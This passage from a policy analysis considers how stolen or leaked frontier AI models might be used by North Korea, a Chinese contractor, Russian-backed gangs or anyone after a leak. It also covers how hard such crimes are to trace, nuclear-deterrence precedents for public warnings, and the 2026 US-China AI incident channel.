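Outsiders would have a fair chance of finding a contractor who advertised the model, because any customer could inform on him, but they could miss one who used it by himself. Foreign pressure could work through the Chinese police by giving Beijing a stronger reason to guard the model and check its suppliers, as the threat of sanctions in 2015 gave it a reason to restrain commercial hacking.

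### A Russian service gives a gang access

A Russian intelligence service might give a gang access to a stolen model as a reward for past favours, or to have the gang attack Ukrainian or NATO targets while Moscow denied involvement. If the service ran the model itself, it could cut off a gang that chose a Russian victim.

But the gang would be bad at keeping secrets. Conti's internal chats leaked within days of the gang declaring support for the war. The Russian state also doesn't normally take a share of ransoms, so it would gain little from letting a gang use its best model for everyday extortion. Russia is unlikely to equip gangs as a general policy. It is more plausible that it would give a gang limited access for a particular operation, though Russian spies who can use the model themselves may see no need for a gang.

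Corruption could give a gang access to a stolen model even if no state policy allowed it. The police official Anton Nesterov sold a hacker a secret FSB database. An officer with a login to a stolen model could sell the password, which is far easier to hand over than several terabytes of weights.

The gang would probably use the model to break into more Western companies and demand larger ransoms. Outsiders might learn of the arrangement from leaked chats, a defector or a member arrested on holiday abroad. Senior Russian officials could end the gang's access at once, so pressure could work if they feared the consequences, but so far they have seen few for protecting gangs.

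### A copy leaks beyond any state's control

A thief's server could be hacked, an employee could sell a copy of the model, or an activist could publish it. Once enough people had the model, no government could decide whether criminals used it.

Most people who got a leaked model would probably use it for fraud, extortion and data theft. Many could not run it themselves and would pay someone who could. The greatest danger would come from the few who did not want money. Someone who hopes to kill as many people as possible does not need victims who can pay, and has no trade or territory to lose. The reassuring argument assumes that such people cannot get a frontier model, but they could get one from a leak without stealing it themselves.

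If someone published the weights, the developer would recognise them quickly, but a quiet trade among a few groups could last for months. Police could threaten companies that host the model and sellers who travel. Once a state had lost the model, threatening that state would not recover the copies. A threat could help only beforehand, by making the state guard the weights more carefully.

| Case | Would the state approve? | Likely crimes | Would outsiders discover the model? | Whom could threats deter? |
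|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea uses a stolen model | Very probably | Cryptocurrency theft, fake job offers, ransomware | Probably not, though they would blame North Korea for the thefts | The state, but probably only from mass violence |
| A Chinese contractor keeps a copy | Probably not | Data sales, fraud, ransomware on the side | Possibly, if it sought customers | The company, through Chinese police |
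| A Russian service gives a gang access | Only for selected operations | Ransomware, disruption of Ukrainian and NATO targets | Possibly, through leaks or arrests | Senior officials, if they believed the threat |
| A copy leaks | No state could decide | Crime of every kind, possibly mass violence | Quickly if public, slowly if private | Hosts and sellers within reach of police |

### Could anyone trace a crime to the theft?

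To hold a state responsible for a crime committed with a stolen model, investigators would have to identify the hackers, show that they had used that model and establish who stole it. Suppose investigators can identify the hackers in 80% of cases, prove which model they used in 20% of those, and prove who stole it in half of the cases where they have proved the first two. They would then establish all three in only 8% of cases (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5).

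Identifying the model is likely to be the hardest step. Lee (2026) notes in *Dark models* that the security company Dream could not tell which model the attackers had used against Taiwan's government in July 2026, although it had studied their files. A sudden increase in attacks would not identify the model either. The Taiwanese company TeamT5 saw Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their attacks after they started using DeepSeek and other open-source models, which anyone can download, for some of the work.

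Investigators could identify a stolen model much more easily if they seized the hackers' computers, as US agents did with the servers behind FaceStealer. They could then compare the model's weights directly with the developer's original. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but an altered copy normally stays far closer to its original than to any independently trained model. If the hackers were renting out the model, investigators could also pose as customers and try the developer's secret test phrase.

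Even a perfect match between a recovered AI model and the original would identify only the company that was robbed, not the thief. By contrast, nuclear forensics, the scientific study of captured nuclear material, aims to find the country that made the material, which is also the country that sold or lost it. To identify who stole a model, investigators would still need evidence from the break-in, which may be old or missing. A developer could help by marking each copy differently, so that investigators could at least tell which data centre a recovered model came from.

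Proof of intent would be even rarer. Levi thought the United States was extraordinarily unlikely to know for certain whether a government had authorised a nuclear transfer, even if it knew exactly where the material came from. Officials in Beijing could similarly blame a contractor, and outsiders might not be able to tell whether those officials had approved the sale.

### Would a public warning help?

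The United States could announce that any state that steals a frontier model, or lets one pass to others, will be held responsible for what people do with it. The precedent is a warning from 9 October 2006, after North Korea announced its first nuclear test. In the White House's *President Bush's Statement on North Korea Nuclear Test* (2006), Bush said the United States would hold North Korea "fully accountable" if it transferred nuclear weapons or material to other states or non-state groups.

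In an interview nine days later, Bush spoke of "a grave consequence" but refused to say how the United States would retaliate, according to AP's *Bush* (2006). In 2008 his national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, extended the warning to any state, group or person that helped terrorists obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, even by providing money or shelter. Boese reports in *U.S. Issues Broad Threat to WMD Accomplices* that the State Department listed possible responses ranging from diplomacy to overwhelming force.

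It is hard to judge whether the warning worked, because North Korea is not known to have given nuclear weapons or material to terrorists but may never have wanted to. The Tobin Project's *Preventing a Nuclear 9/11* describes a deliberate transfer by any state as highly unlikely, because retaliation could destroy the government responsible. Governments feared such retaliation even without a specific warning.

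North Korea's help with Syria's reactor is the main evidence that Bush's warning didn't work. In The Cipher Brief, Ambassador Joe DeTrani calls the help a clear violation that brought no consequences. But US officials later said that construction began in 2001, and the reactor was almost ready when Israel bombed it in September 2007. Much of the help must therefore have come before the warning. Even so, the lack of punishment gave North Korea reason to doubt the next warning.

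A promise to punish every use of a stolen model would have the same weakness. The United States did not quickly impose a new penalty on North Korea for stealing $6.3 billion, so nobody would expect it to retaliate over a single fraud. In an article that Boese quotes, a former US national security official said that "a declaratory policy you can't carry out is the worst thing imaginable". A credible warning would reserve the strongest response for mass deaths or severe damage to essential services, and name smaller penalties for lesser crimes.

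The warning should also not discourage a state from admitting that it has lost a model. Suppose a government discovers that a contractor has sold a stolen model to dangerous buyers. If it stays silent, it has a 20% chance of being exposed and receiving a penalty of 100, so its expected loss is 20. If confessing would bring a certain penalty of 50, it will stay silent. Confessing is the better choice only if the penalty for it is below 20.

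Levi made this argument about Russia and Pakistan, where thieves might steal nuclear material. He wanted the United States to rule out retaliation against them, so that they would report a theft in time for others to help find the material. He treated North Korea differently because its leaders might sell material deliberately. He recommended threatening North Korea with retaliation for any transfer, whether or not its leaders had approved it, because an exception for unauthorised transfers would give them an easy excuse. He also wanted the United States to say that it would act on very strong but imperfect evidence, and that North Korea would suffer less if it helped to stop an attack.

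The same distinction would be useful for AI models. A broad threat makes sense against North Korea, where a rogue seller is unlikely and the government would profit from the crimes. With China, it is more important to learn quickly that a contractor has lost control of a copy. But unlike a country that had lost its own uranium, China would be reporting the loss of something it had stolen, so a complete pardon would make theft more attractive. The United States could keep a moderate penalty for the theft, add a much heavier one for serious harm and reduce both for prompt help.

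Levi also advised the United States to trace even small amounts of smuggled nuclear material and publish the results, because a record of success would make later threats more believable. AI developers and governments could likewise trace stolen API keys and minor leaks and publish what they find. The American accusations against six Chinese companies in September 2026 were a start, but they included little evidence that outsiders could check.

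### The US-China incident channel

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, which could be used to report such a loss, and to hold a separate dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Some have likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Both governments confirmed the agreement in nearly identical words, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

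The channel could help in several of the cases above. US officials could tell Beijing that a stolen model had turned up at a Chinese company and ask Chinese police to seize it. China could explain that criminals had carried out an attack that looked like a military operation. If a copy had leaked, each country could tell the other which systems were in danger, and both would have a strong reason to cooperate because neither could expect whoever obtained it to spare its citizens.

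But notification between the two governments, as publicly described, fits stolen models badly. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said either government should be able to notify the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A Chinese official who reported trouble with a stolen American model would be confessing to the theft. The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing not to treat a report as an admission of guilt.

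As of mid-November, they also had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what would happen after an alert. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The United States had wanted the September talks to cover cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, Chen reported for Reuters, but the published agreement does not mention such cooperation.

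Regular meetings might make the channel more useful. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren conclude from the two countries' long-running talks about military safety at sea that such contacts last when officials meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and see a practical benefit. Stolen and leaked models could be one such subject, because officials could agree on what to report without settling who stole what in the past.

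North Korea and Russia do not take part in the channel, so Washington would need other ways to reach them. North Korea would also have little to report, since its government would itself probably be using the model for crime.
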